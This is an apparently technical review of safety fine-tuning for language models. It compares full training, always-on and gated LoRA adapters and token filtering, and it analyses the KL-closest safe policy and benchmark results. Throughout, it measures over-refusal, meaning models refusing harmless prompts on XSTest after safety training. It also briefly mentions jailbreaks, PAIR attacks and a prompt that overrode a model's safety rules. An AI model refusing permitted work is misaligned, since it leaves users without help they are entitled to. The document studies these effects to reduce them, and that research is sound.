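# Frozen-backbone and full safety fine-tuning: what each does to answers that were already safe

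## Policies, safe generations and frozen backbones

Safety fine-tuning is further training meant to stop a language model from producing harmful answers. Most chat models that undergo it have already had some safety training and handle most requests well. Such a model will explain how to kill a Python process (stop a running program) and will refuse to explain how to kill a person. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses this contrast to show that a harmless request and a harmful one can differ by only a few words.

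Neither answer needs fixing. Developers train the model further because it fails on other prompts, for instance by complying when someone presents a harmful request as part of a story. But this training can also change the answer about Python and the refusal about killing. The model may now refuse the Python question, which is over-refusal, or get the command wrong. It may still refuse the request about killing, but curtly, where it used to offer the user some help.

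Both answers are already-safe generations, meaning safe responses that the original model would have given without further training, whether they help or refuse. The safety tax, or alignment tax, is the general ability or helpfulness that a model loses through safety training. Researchers disagree about how to avoid it. Some would freeze the original model and correct its responses only when they turn unsafe. Others think the training can act on every response, provided that developers choose the right data or restrict which weights can change. Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as leaving a model unchanged.

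### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the prompt and the text so far. The software picks one token, either at random according to those probabilities or by taking the most likely one (greedy decoding), adds it to the text and runs the model again.

The policy is the full set of these probabilities: for every prompt x and every unfinished response, how likely each next token is. Their product along the way is the probability of a complete response y:

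π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

A trajectory is a response as the model generates it, and a prefix is the unfinished text at any stage. Before producing the next-token probabilities, the network computes hidden states, which are lists of numbers that encode the text so far (about four thousand numbers per token in a model with nine billion weights). A small classifier can use a hidden state to estimate whether the response is likely to become dangerous.

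Such an estimate makes sense only because risk can be a property of a response as well as of a prompt. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a prefix as the probability that the response ends up safe if the model continues from there. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 95 times in 100. Before the first token, the value is 0.95. If the response opens with "Sure, here is", the value may drop to 0.1, and if it opens with "I can't help", the value may rise to nearly 1, although the prompt is the same. *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this observation and switches a safety component on and off in the middle of a response. Labelling a prompt harmful or harmless cannot pick out the already-safe generations, because one harmful prompt can lead to both safe and unsafe responses.

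### Ways to train, and what to train

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the training that follows pretraining into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in a set of example answers. For safety, the examples are mostly harmful prompts with good refusals. Preference fine-tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as preferred by a judge. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known shortcut for this, DPO, which raises the preferred answer's probability against the other's, measuring both relative to a fixed reference copy of the model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes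 the high-scoring ones more likely.

Any of these methods can update all of the model's weights, which is full safety fine-tuning, or only a small added part. The usual added part is a LoRA adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave a weight matrix W frozen and add to it the product of two thin trainable matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k. The rank r is small, often 8 or 16, and α is a constant that scales the update. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 8 hold 65,536 in total. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original before training. After training, a developer can add the scaled product of B and A to W, so that the adapter doesn't slow the model down in use, and can later subtract it to recover W.

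With the original weights as the backbone, developers have four arrangements to choose from:

1. Train all the weights. Every response then comes from the new model.
2. Freeze the backbone and add an always-on adapter. Every response passes through W + (α/r)BA.
3. Freeze the backbone and gate the adapter. The layers use W + g(α/r)BA, where a risk estimate sets g. In the system of Ma and colleagues g is 0 or 1 and can change from one token to the next. In *CLEAR* (2026) it lies anywhere between 0 and 1 and stays fixed for the whole response.
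4. Freeze the model and filter its tokens. Einbinder and colleagues estimate the value of the prefix that each candidate token would create, strike out the candidates below a threshold c, and scale up the remaining probabilities until they sum to one. The model's own computation stays as it was.

A moderation filter that blocks a finished response also leaves the model alone, but it supplies nothing to put in the blocked response's place.

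### Frozen weights, changed policy

A model's policy can change even while its stored weights stay frozen. With an always-on adapter, a layer that used to compute Wx now computes Wx + (α/r)BAx for every input x, whether the prompt is the Python question or a request to make a weapon. Every response therefore depends on the adapter as well as on W.

*CLEAR* trains Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, on one set of safety data in three ways and tests each version on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The original model solves 75.1 per cent of the problems. Training all the weights lowers this to 66.3 per cent. Freezing the backbone and training an always-on adapter of only 3.4 million weights gives 66.7 per cent, so freezing eight billion weights preserved less than half a point. The gated adapter keeps 73.5 per cent. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B-it,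 the original scores 46.5 per cent, full training 38.1, the always-on adapter 38.2 and the gated adapter 41.6. Freezing again made almost no difference, and the gate recovered less than half of the loss.

However, an always-on adapter may do little damage. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained one on a small reasoning model's own safe answers. The model's GSM8K score went from 72.5 to 72.4 per cent, and its average over four reasoning tests fell by about one point. The adapter takes part in every response in both experiments, but how much it changes them depends on what it has learned.

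### Three meanings of "unchanged"

A researcher who writes that a method leaves safe answers unchanged may mean any of three things, and they are far apart.

The strictest standard requires the same next-token probabilities as the original policy at every prefix. A hard gate meets it for as long as it stays shut, because setting g = 0 removes the adapter from the formula and leaves only the original policy. Two runs may still produce different texts if the software samples at random, but they draw on the same probabilities. The dial in *CLEAR* cannot quite meet the standard because it is set by a sigmoid, whose output gets close to zero but never reaches it, so the adapter always contributes at least slightly.

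In a weaker sense, training preserves safe answers if it keeps their odds relative to one another the same. Suppose the original policy gives one safe answer a probability of 0.6, another safe answer 0.3 and an unsafe answer 0.1. Removing the unsafe answer and sharing its probability proportionally between the safe ones raises them to two thirds and one third, so the first is still twice as likely as the second. Lee and colleagues treat this distribution, the original policy conditioned on a safe outcome, as the ideal target for safety training.

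Token filtering preserves the relative odds of the allowed tokens at each step, but it can change the relative odds of whole safe responses. Suppose half of all responses open with token A and are always safe, and the other half open with B and turn unsafe half the time at the next token. Among the original safe responses, those opening with A are twice as common as those opening with B. A filter with a threshold below one half allows both openings and then blocks the unsafe continuation of B, so the two openings become equally common.

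In the loosest sense, a model is unchanged if its benchmark scores stay the same. With the gated adapter from *CLEAR*, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model keeps its GSM8K score of exactly 82.18 per cent, but its refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rise from 4.0 to 6.4 per cent. The mathematics score alone does not reflect that change.

### Measuring the distance between two policies

The research repeatedly uses two measures of the difference between probability distributions. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions give each outcome. The KL divergence of P from Q is the sum of P · ln(P/Q) over all outcomes. Both are zero exactly when the two distributions are the same.

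Take the Python question again and sort all possible responses into "helps" and "refuses". Say the original policy gives these 0.98 and 0.02, and the retrained one 0.88 and 0.12. Then:

- total variation = ½(0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10
- KL(new ‖ old) = 0.88 · ln(0.88/0.98) + 0.12 · ln(0.12/0.02) ≈ 0.120
- KL(old ‖ new) ≈ 0.070

The total variation means that one tenth of the probability has moved from helping to refusing. KL divergence responds to ratios, so it is 0.120 because refusal has become six times as likely. It also depends on the order of the two policies, and it becomes infinite if the first policy gives any probability to a response that the second rules out. Sorting responses into two groups can hide part of the distance, because neither number changes if the retrained model still helps but in quite different words.

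KL divergence also appears in ordinary training. Rafailov and colleagues give the standard objective for reinforcement learning from preferences as the average reward minus β · KL(trained policy ‖ reference policy), where β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference. This kind of training therefore already pulls the model towards its original policy. However, the penalty only discourages departures, and it applies only to the prompts in the training set.

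### What the common tests measure

Most papers report benchmark scores but not distances between policies. If the first token determines whether the model helps, a score measured under greedy decoding changes only when the more likely option changes. The shift from 98:2 to 88:12 would therefore not affect the score, because helping is still more likely.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) measures harmful compliance using 510 behaviours that a public model should not exhibit, from cybercrime to harassment, 110 of which involve images. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which a classifier judges that the model did the harmful thing. Lower is better, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Mazeika and colleagues found that, with older scoring methods, the rate could shift by up to 30 per cent depending on how many tokens the model was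 allowed to write, and they fixed that number at 512. The strength of the attack also varies between papers. *CLEAR* scores one response to each behaviour, whereas Ma and colleagues also report results after ten attempts by PAIR, an automated attack.

XSTest is designed to detect that kind of model, using 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as one asking where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. When Röttger and colleagues tried it on Meta's Llama 2 chat model with its original standing instructions, the model refused 38 per cent of the harmless prompts outright and another 21.6 per cent in part. They labelled the responses by hand. *CLEAR* counts any response that opens with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, even if an answer follows. Ma and colleagues report a single percentage of correct behaviour across the harmless and unsafe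 prompts, so higher is better. XSTest figures from different papers are therefore not directly comparable. The test is also small, so the rise from 4.0 to 6.4 per cent in the Qwen model amounts to six prompts.

Safety researchers use GSM8K, a set of math word problems unrelated to safety, to check whether safety training has harmed a model's other abilities. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced the 8,500 problems, about 1,000 of them for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and sixteen people share them equally, so each person gets six. The score depends only on the final number, so a model can change how it reasons without lowering its score.

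The test is sensitive because each solution is a chain of steps, and one that goes wrong early seldom recovers. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes eight steps in a row about 92 per cent of the time; at 97 per cent per step, that falls to 78 per cent. A disturbance too slight to notice in conversation can therefore lower the score by many points. With about 1,000 problems, a score near 75 per cent has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points. The 1.6-point difference between the original Llama model and its gated version may well be due to chance, but the eight points that the always-on adapter lost are too many for chance to explain.

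## The smallest change that removes unsafe answers

The smallest change that stops a policy from ever giving an unsafe answer can serve as a baseline for every method of safety training or correction, because anything a method changes beyond that is not needed for safety.

### The closest safe policy

Fix a prompt x and suppose that a reliable judge can label every complete response safe or unsafe. Let α be the probability that the original policy π gives a safe response. Conditioning π on safety means deleting the unsafe responses and dividing the probability of each remaining one by α, so that the total is one again:

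π\*(y | x) = π(y | x) / α if y is safe, and 0 if it is not.

Now take any policy r that gives only safe responses. On those responses π equals α · π\*, and therefore

KL(r ‖ π) = Σ r(y) · ln[ r(y) / (α · π\*(y)) ] = −ln α + KL(r ‖ π\*).

The first term is the same for every r. The second is zero if r is π\* and positive otherwise. So π\* is the safe policy closest to the original, and −ln α is the smallest change that makes every answer safe. This minimum is 0.051 for a model that answers safely 95 times in 100, 0.69 for one that does so half the time, and 4.6 for one that does so once in 100 times.

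Lee and colleagues prove the result in this form for safety training, but it is older. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) brought it to language models from information geometry, where the equation is called the Pythagorean identity. The distance from r to π equals the distance from r to π\* plus the distance from π\* to π.

The opposite order, KL(π ‖ r), is infinite for every completely safe policy, so it cannot rank such policies. *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) states its objective in that order, but the formula it derives is the conditioned policy above.

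They also solve a softer version, in which the model must be safe with probability s instead of always. The closest policy then multiplies the probability of every safe response by s/α and of every unsafe one by (1 − s)/(1 − α). Starting from α = 0.9, reaching 99 per cent safety requires a divergence of 0.071 from the original policy, and reaching 100 per cent requires 0.105, so the last percentage point accounts for about a third of the total. Fine-tuning stops short of 100 per cent because it never pushes the probability of any token to exactly zero, as Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) observe in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*.

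### How far a benchmark score can move

Conditioning moves a total probability of 1 − α from the unsafe responses to the safe ones, so the total variation between π\* and π is exactly 1 − α. Lee and colleagues conclude from this that the average of any score between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, cannot shift by more than 1 − α. Only the probability that moves can change the average, and moving it changes the score by at most 1.

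When Lee and colleagues ran a safety classifier over the original models' answers to harmless prompts, it rejected between 0.6 and 1.1 per cent for four Qwen3 models, and 11 per cent for the smallest DeepSeek model they tried. So the ideal policy for a Qwen3 model could lose about one point at most on those prompts.

The Llama model in *CLEAR* lost more than eight points on GSM8K, whether it was trained in full or with an always-on adapter. For the ideal policy to lose that much, at least eight per cent of the original model's answers to school mathematics problems would have to be unsafe. Answers to such problems are hardly ever unsafe, so nearly all of the loss came from how the model was trained rather than from the removal of unsafe answers.

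The ideal policy would have to change the model more on prompts that invite harm. On the three safety datasets that Einbinder and colleagues use, the unmodified model answers safely 84, 76 and 86 per cent of the time. Averaged over the prompts in each dataset, the ideal policy would therefore have to move 16, 24 and 14 per cent of the probability from unsafe answers to safe ones.

The corollary describes the ideal policy, which a trained model only approximates. Lee and colleagues extend the bound to the trained model by adding √(δ/2), where δ is the KL divergence of π\* from that model. Even a δ of 0.01 adds about seven points to the bound. This is a worst case, but falling slightly short of the ideal policy in training could lower a mathematics score more than removing every unsafe answer would.

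### Where the removed probability goes

Removing the unsafe answers must make at least some safe answers more likely. The probabilities of the safe answers sum to α under the original policy and must sum to one under the new policy, so the remaining 1 − α has to be distributed among them. Conditioning on safety distributes it in proportion to their original probabilities, making each safe answer 1/α times as likely as before.

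Safe answers therefore keep their relative odds. Kim and colleagues see this as protecting what the model knows. If it was 100 times as likely to place the first potato farms in South America as in Africa, it still is. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) adds that no other method preserves all such ratios. Preserving them means multiplying every safe probability by the same constant, and only 1/α makes the new probabilities sum to one.

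The plainest way to sample from π\* is to let the original model write a complete response, throw it away if it is unsafe and try again. The probability of ending up with a given safe response y is

π(y) · [1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + …] = π(y) / α.

A user whose first draft was safe receives that draft. Safe answers become more probable only because users who would have received an unsafe answer now get a new, safe one. Getting a safe draft takes 1/α drafts on average, which is about 1.05 at α = 0.95 and 100 at α = 0.01. The user also has to wait for a complete draft before seeing any of it.

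### The same policy, token by token

A model can also produce π\* from left to right without discarding drafts, provided that it has access to the value V of each prefix, meaning the chance that the original model would end safely from there. Bayes' rule gives

π\*(token | prefix) = π(token | prefix) · V(prefix + token) / V(prefix).

When the values are multiplied along a whole response, they cancel in pairs, leaving the value of the finished text (1 or 0) divided by the value before the first token (α). This gives the conditioned policy again. Meng and colleagues derive the formula for any yes-or-no rule about the finished text. Nie, Meng and colleagues identify it in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) as a Doob transform, a standard way to condition a random process on how it will end.

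No value exceeds one, so a token can become at most 1/V(prefix) times as likely. At a prefix with a value of 0.99, that is a rise of at most about one per cent. If all continuations are equally safe, the formula does not change their probabilities.

Where the continuations differ in safety, however, the ideal policy changes token probabilities well before anything unsafe appears. In the earlier example of a harmful request that the model refuses 95 times in 100, the opening "Sure, here is" lowers the value from 0.95 to 0.1. Conditioning therefore cuts the probability of that opening to about a tenth of what it was, although the three words are harmless in themselves. Kim and colleagues give the example of a rule against the word "malaria". A policy conditioned on that rule makes a sentence about mosquitoes and rising risk less likely from its beginning, whereas a filter that blocks the word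 acts only when the word would come next.

The KL ideal therefore conflicts with the strictest sense of "unchanged". A gate that leaves every next-token probability alone until danger appears cannot reproduce π\* unless all the earlier continuations were equally safe.

### Two openings

In a variant of the earlier example with two openings, the response opens with token A with probability 0.8 and with token B with probability 0.2. As before, responses that open with A are always safe, and those that open with B are safe half the time. The original policy thus gives probability 0.8 to A, 0.1 to B with a safe ending and 0.1 to B with an unsafe one, so α is 0.9.

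The values are 1 after A and 0.5 after B. The token formula gives A a probability of 0.8 · 1/0.9 = 0.889 and B a probability of 0.2 · 0.5/0.9 = 0.111. After B, the unsafe ending has a value of 0, so the safe ending has probability 1. The KL divergence from the original is −ln 0.9, or 0.105.

A filter might instead remove only the unsafe last token. This leaves A at 0.8 and raises B with a safe ending from 0.1 to 0.2, for a KL divergence of 0.2 · ln 2 = 0.139. Einbinder and colleagues prove, by the same argument as above, that removing tokens and rescaling the rest is the smallest KL change to a next-token distribution that avoids those tokens. But making the smallest change at each step need not give the smallest total change. Here the total is larger than necessary because the model has already chosen B too often by the time the filter acts.

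A gate that fires after B and switches to a refusal keeps A at exactly 0.8 but removes both the safe and unsafe endings of B. The safe ending is 0.1 out of 0.9, or 11 per cent of the original safe answers. The gate cannot block only the unsafe ending because both endings share the prefix B. A judge that reads complete responses and replaces only the unsafe ones with a refusal would keep both A and the safe ending of B.

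| Method | A | B, safe ending | B, unsafe ending | New refusal | Total variation | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Condition on safety | 0.889 | 0.111 | 0 | – | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| Strike out the unsafe last token | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | – | 0.1 | 0.139 |
| Refuse after every B | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | about 1.06 |
| Replace complete unsafe responses | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | about 0.46 |

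The last two KL figures depend on the assumption that the original model would have written that refusal about one time in a thousand. If the refusal were rarer, both figures would be larger.

Three of the methods tie at a total variation of 0.1. No safe policy can go lower, since the 0.1 probability on unsafe responses has to move to safe ones. Any method that does this reaches the minimum as long as it never makes a safe response less likely. The three methods differ in KL divergence, which also depends on how unlikely the responses that gain probability were under the original model.

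### Lessons from grammar masks

Researchers who need models to write valid code or database queries ran into this problem before safety researchers did. At each step, their software removes every token that cannot lead to valid text and scales up the probabilities of the rest. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked Mixtral, an open model, for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and it complied about 90 per cent of the time. When they imposed a grammar that allowed only strings of five digits, with 00000 as the only one that could start with 0, the output ended in 1 only 30 per cent of the time. The model still started with 0 about as often as with 1, and after a 0 the grammar allowed only four more zeros.

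Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, analyze the same grammar for a model that picks each digit at random. Of the 32 possible strings, 17 are valid, and conditioning gives each of them a probability of 1/17. Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2 and leaves the other sixteen valid strings at their original 1/32 each. So a method can preserve the exact probabilities of sixteen out of seventeen acceptable answers and still badly skew the output, because all the probability taken from the removed answers goes to the seventeenth.

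Nie and colleagues prove that masking agrees with conditioning only if all the allowed tokens at each step have the same value. When they had Qwen3-8B write balanced brackets, the total variation distance between the masked and conditioned distributions was 0.996, close to the maximum of 1. Without the mask, the model produced a valid string only about once in ten million attempts.

That result has little bearing on prompts that a model already handles well. A mask that removes only hopeless tokens, from which no safe ending is possible, never makes a safe response less likely. The masked and conditioned policies therefore both give each safe response at least its original probability, and can differ only in how they distribute the remaining 1 − α. With α at 0.95, they are at most 0.05 apart. The gap can become very wide on prompts where an attack gets the model to comply nearly every time.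 A filter that also removes merely risky tokens, as the value filter does, can remove safe responses too, so it doesn't guarantee that they stay at least as likely as before.

Masking remains common because the exact values are hard to compute. Kim and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient token-by-token model can match the conditioned distribution in every case. In their proof, a model writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a rule accepts only correct solutions. The conditioned model would write only solvable puzzles, so one could use its token probabilities to tell whether any given puzzle has a solution, a problem with no known fast method. This is a worst case, and ordinary safety judgements may be easier.

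For grammars, there are good approximations of the conditioned distribution. Özgü and colleagues train a small model on 1,000 of a language model's own completions, each labeled valid or invalid. The best versions of their correction cut the KL divergence from the conditioned distribution to between a fifth and a quarter of what it is under masking. Their method also uses a parser to track exactly where the text stands in the grammar, and there is no equivalent tool for safety.

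The effect of an estimation error depends on the prompt. Nie and colleagues show that if every estimated value is within δ of the truth, the resulting next-token distribution is within δ/(V̄ − δ) of the ideal in total variation, where V̄ is the average value of the allowed tokens. With δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.059 if V̄ is 0.9. If V̄ is 0.1, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1. The ideal policy is therefore easiest to approximate on prompts where the model needs the least correction.

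### Spreading or rerouting

Conditioning spreads the removed probability over all the safe answers. A developer may prefer to reroute it, leaving each safe answer at its original probability and sending the whole 1 − α to a replacement, such as a clear refusal. The two methods stay equally close to the original model by total variation, and spreading is always at least as close by KL divergence. But that advantage depends on having a reliable judge and on wanting more of whatever safe answers the original model gives.

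Neither is certain under attack. Suppose a jailbreak prompt makes the model comply so often that the judge accepts only 5 per cent of its responses, and a fifth of those (1 per cent of the total) are harmful answers the judge missed. Spreading makes every accepted response 20 times as likely, so harmful answers make up 20 per cent of the output. Rerouting to a refusal leaves them at 1 per cent, so it is clearly the better policy on this prompt, even though its KL divergence is larger.

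On a harmless prompt with α at 0.99, either method moves only one per cent of the probability. Spreading is better for the user here because it replaces the rare bad answer with another ordinary one, while rerouting would refuse a reasonable question. Training a model on its own accepted answers is meant to spread the probability, and a gate that replaces a response with a refusal is meant to reroute it. Ranking the two by KL divergence alone would penalize the gate for refusing, even where its designers wanted a refusal.

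## First view: change the policy only when a response turns unsafe

The case for a gate is that an aligned model seldom fails. Ma and colleagues, who built SafeRI, work with vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Their main model is Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion weights that has already had safety training. Before they add anything, it responds safely to 95.5 per cent of the harmful requests taken from SPA-VL, a dataset of questions about images, and to 99.6 per cent of those in AdvBench, a list of plainly harmful instructions. More safety training would be meant to fix the few remaining failures, but an always-on correction would also act on every other response, including the refusals that the model already gets right.

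The argument is also about timing. A prompt filter acts before the model has written anything, and a response filter acts only after the harmful text exists. Ma and colleagues prefer to estimate the risk at every token, leave the original policy unchanged while the response is safe, and switch on a LoRA adapter just as it starts to become unsafe. The adapter switches off again once the risk has passed.

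### The gate, token by token

The estimate comes from a risk head, a linear classifier with only 8,194 weights. It takes the hidden state of the last token in the final layer and turns it into two probabilities, safe and unsafe. With r for the unsafe probability, each step goes as follows:

1. The model processes the prefix with the adapter on or off, as the previous step decided. This yields both the probabilities for the next token and the hidden state from which the head computes r.
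2. The software picks the token.
3. If r is above 0.8, a counter jumps to 8. If not, the counter drops by one, unless it is already at zero.
4. The adapter is on for the following token if the counter is above zero.

A single alarm therefore switches the adapter on for eight tokens, and another alarm within those eight restarts the count. The adapter has rank 16 and about 6.1 million weights, in five middle layers of the 32-layer model.

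Because r comes out of the same computation as the next token's probabilities, it comes too late to affect that token. The original model therefore always writes the first token of a response and the token right after the flagged prefix. A single token is seldom harmful by itself, but the adapter has to continue from it.

In one of the paper's examples, a user sends a picture of a nuclear explosion and asks how to manufacture such weapons. The original model's response describes the picture, suggests that the request may be for research, and starts to give details. With the gate, the response opens with the same description but then turns into a refusal, and the adapter then switches off.

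### Learning when to act and what to write

Ma and colleagues draw all their training examples from the SPA-VL dataset. *SPA-VL* (2024), which introduced it, collected answers to its questions from twelve models, including Google's Gemini with a prompt that overrode its safety rules. Ma and colleagues use a group of AI agents to pick out answers that become unsafe and find where each one first turns. They discard the text after that point, and a stronger model replaces it with a short transition, such as "I should stop here", followed by a complete safe response. Each training example contains the user's request, the answer up to the turn (the pre-risk prefix), the transition and the safe continuation.

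Training has two stages, and the backbone stays frozen in both. In the first, Ma and colleagues train the risk head. They label the hidden state at the end of the pre-risk prefix "imminent risk", label a sample of earlier states "ordinary", and leave out the rest. Because they label only one state per answer as risky, the head should learn to detect when a response is about to turn unsafe rather than react to the topic of the request.

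They then freeze the head and train the adapter to predict the transition and the safe continuation, using the loss

L = −(1/|S|) · Σ log p(yₜ | q, y₍<t₎), summed over t in S,

where q is the request and S contains only the positions of those two parts. The request and the pre-risk prefix serve as context, but the adapter gets no credit for predicting them. It learns to steer away from trouble, and it never practises starting a response or answering a harmless question.

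Ma and colleagues concede that the turning point isn't always a single token, because risk can build gradually. A boundary placed too early causes needless corrections, while one placed too late lets harmful text through. They also note that training uses fixed answers. Other models wrote those answers, so neither the head nor the adapter learns from Qwen3.5's own mistakes.

### Results on four models

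The main comparison covers four versions of each model: the original, the gated one, one with the same adapter always on, and one trained with DPO. The safety average covers SPA-VL, AdvBench, XSTest, HADES (harmful requests hidden in doctored images) and MSSBench (requests whose danger depends on what the picture shows). The general average covers MMBench (multiple-choice questions about images), MM-Vet (open questions that combine several skills) and BLINK (fine visual perception). Higher scores are better throughout.

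| Model | Version | Safety average | XSTest | MSSBench | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Original | 86.56 | 90.50 | 52.33 | 67.85 |
| | Gated | 88.88 | 90.50 | 56.92 | 67.64 |
| | Always on | 89.41 | 81.33 | 66.12 | 60.44 |
| | DPO | 88.85 | 86.89 | 57.81 | 44.95 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Original | 87.57 | 90.22 | 53.52 | 66.32 |
| | Gated | 88.28 | 89.00 | 54.25 | 64.85 |
| | Always on | 87.83 | 79.78 | 59.54 | 57.17 |
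| | DPO | 84.17 | 77.11 | 52.76 | 48.54 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Original | 86.54 | 87.78 | 52.70 | 61.05 |
| | Gated | 87.70 | 89.50 | 54.08 | 62.21 |
| | Always on | 84.68 | 69.33 | 54.08 | 44.82 |
| | DPO | 83.18 | 74.67 | 50.46 | 40.30 |
| Llama3.2-Vision-11B | Original | 83.49 | 89.56 | 52.45 | 59.45 |
| | Gated | 84.27 | 85.50 | 54.84 | 58.93 |
| | Always on | 85.64 | 81.10 | 59.25 | 54.84 |
| | DPO | 86.74 | 84.96 | 54.84 | 45.81 |

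The gate raises the safety average on all four models, by 0.7 to 2.3 points, and changes the general average by at most 1.5 points. When the same adapter is always on, the general average falls by 4.6 to 16.2 points. As with school mathematics, very little of that loss could have been necessary for safety.

Always-on correction also does much worse on XSTest. On the 9B model, the gated version ties with the original at 90.50, while the always-on version drops to 81.33. However, XSTest has 450 prompts, so the share of correct responses in one run must be a multiple of 1/450. This holds for the always-on scores of the three Qwen models but for none of the four gated scores, which are all multiples of half a point and would fit a test of 200 prompts. If the versions answered different sets of prompts, or the scoring differed, the gap is less certain than it looks.

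Ma and colleagues also tried three other defences that act while the 9B model generates its response. The model's general average was 57.23 with SafeProbing, 61.90 with IMMUNE and 66.11 with DTR. None of the three matched the gate on safety either.

The gate slows the model down. On 20 harmful SPA-VL requests, the original model took 7.5 seconds per response, the always-on version 5.0 and the gated version 8.9. The always-on version was fastest because it wrote short refusals. Multiplying response time by generation speed gives about 246 tokens per response for the original, 68 for the always-on version and 183 for the gated one, so the gated version took longer than the original even though it wrote less. Ma and colleagues give no timings for harmless requests, which would make up most of the traffic in ordinary use.

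### An adapter trained only on corrections

These results support the gate only to the extent that the always-on version is a fair comparison. In every training example, the adapter has to break off an unsafe answer and continue safely. If it stays on during a question about a bus timetable, its training didn't cover that situation, and it may well interrupt a safe answer. Developers who intend an adapter to stay on would normally include harmless requests with helpful answers in its training data.

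*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes such a mixture for models that point out people and objects in images by giving coordinates. The mixture combines refusals of harmful requests, harmless requests that look risky, and 1,548 ordinary examples of locating things. Leaving out each kind of harmless example caused a different failure. The small reasoning model that Lee and colleagues trained on its own safe answers lost only about one point with an adapter that was always on. So the 7.4-point drop on Qwen3.5-9B shows the effect of leaving on an adapter trained only on corrections, and a better-trained one might lose far fewer points. The gate still has a practical advantage, because its adapter needs no harmless examples.

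The DPO result also calls for caution, because it does not show that DPO must cause such a large loss. The score fell 23 points, from 67.85 to 44.95, but *SPA-VL* reports no significant loss of general ability from DPO on the same dataset. The drop may have occurred because the preferred answers came from older and often weaker models, so training pulled Qwen3.5 towards a worse policy than its own.

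Ma and colleagues also tuned the gate on the tests that they use to judge it. They tried several thresholds on the 9B model and measured the change from the original in an average of five tests, four for safety plus MM-Vet:

| Threshold | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average | −1.17 | −0.48 | −0.45 | +1.46 | +0.89 |

At a threshold of 0, the adapter is on from the second token, and the result is reassuringly close to the always-on version's −1.22 on the same tests in the main results. But the 1.46 points at 0.8 can also be computed from the main results, so the sweep and the final evaluation share their test data. Picking the best of five thresholds on that data makes the gate look better than it is, and the jump of almost two points between 0.7 and 0.8 suggests that the choice matters.

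The choice of layers mattered less. Putting the adapter in the first five layers raised the safety average by 1.71 points, compared with 2.32 points for the middle five or the last five. The general average stayed within 0.4 points of the original in all three cases.

### Harmless answers that changed anyway

Ma and colleagues use greedy decoding (temperature 0), so a response in which the gate never opens should match the original word for word. If the gate never opened on the general tests, the scores should be identical.

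The averages look stable partly because gains on one test cancel losses on another. On the 2B model, MMBench rises from 64.36 to 73.37 while MM-Vet falls from 70.76 to 66.14. On Llama, BLINK gains 2.7 points and MM-Vet loses 2.9. The nine-point rise on MMBench means that at least nine per cent of the questions were marked differently than before.

Gate openings are one explanation. The original and gated policies produce the same text until the gate first opens, so on any prompt the total variation between them is at most the probability that it opens. The experiments with different windows suggest that it does open on harmless questions:

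| Adapter stays on for | Safety average | General average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 88.84 | 65.00 |
| 8 tokens | 88.88 | 67.64 |
| 12 tokens | 86.54 | 67.07 |

Shortening the correction window from eight tokens to four lowered the general average by 2.6 points, even though the window's length can't affect a response in which the gate stays closed. Either the gate opened on a fair number of harmless questions, or the scores vary by that much for unrelated reasons. The drop is also surprising because a shorter window should disturb harmless answers less. Perhaps stopping a correction halfway leaves the response worse than finishing it.

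Responses can vary for unrelated reasons even at temperature 0. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order depends on the hardware and on how many requests run together. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the difference can reverse their ranking and change the rest of the response. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models in twelve hardware and batch configurations each. In a common 16-bit number format, the standard deviation of accuracy was between 0.8 and 1.9 points for the two models that answer without extended reasoning. For one of the reasoning models, it reached 9 points on AIME'24, a short mathematics contest.

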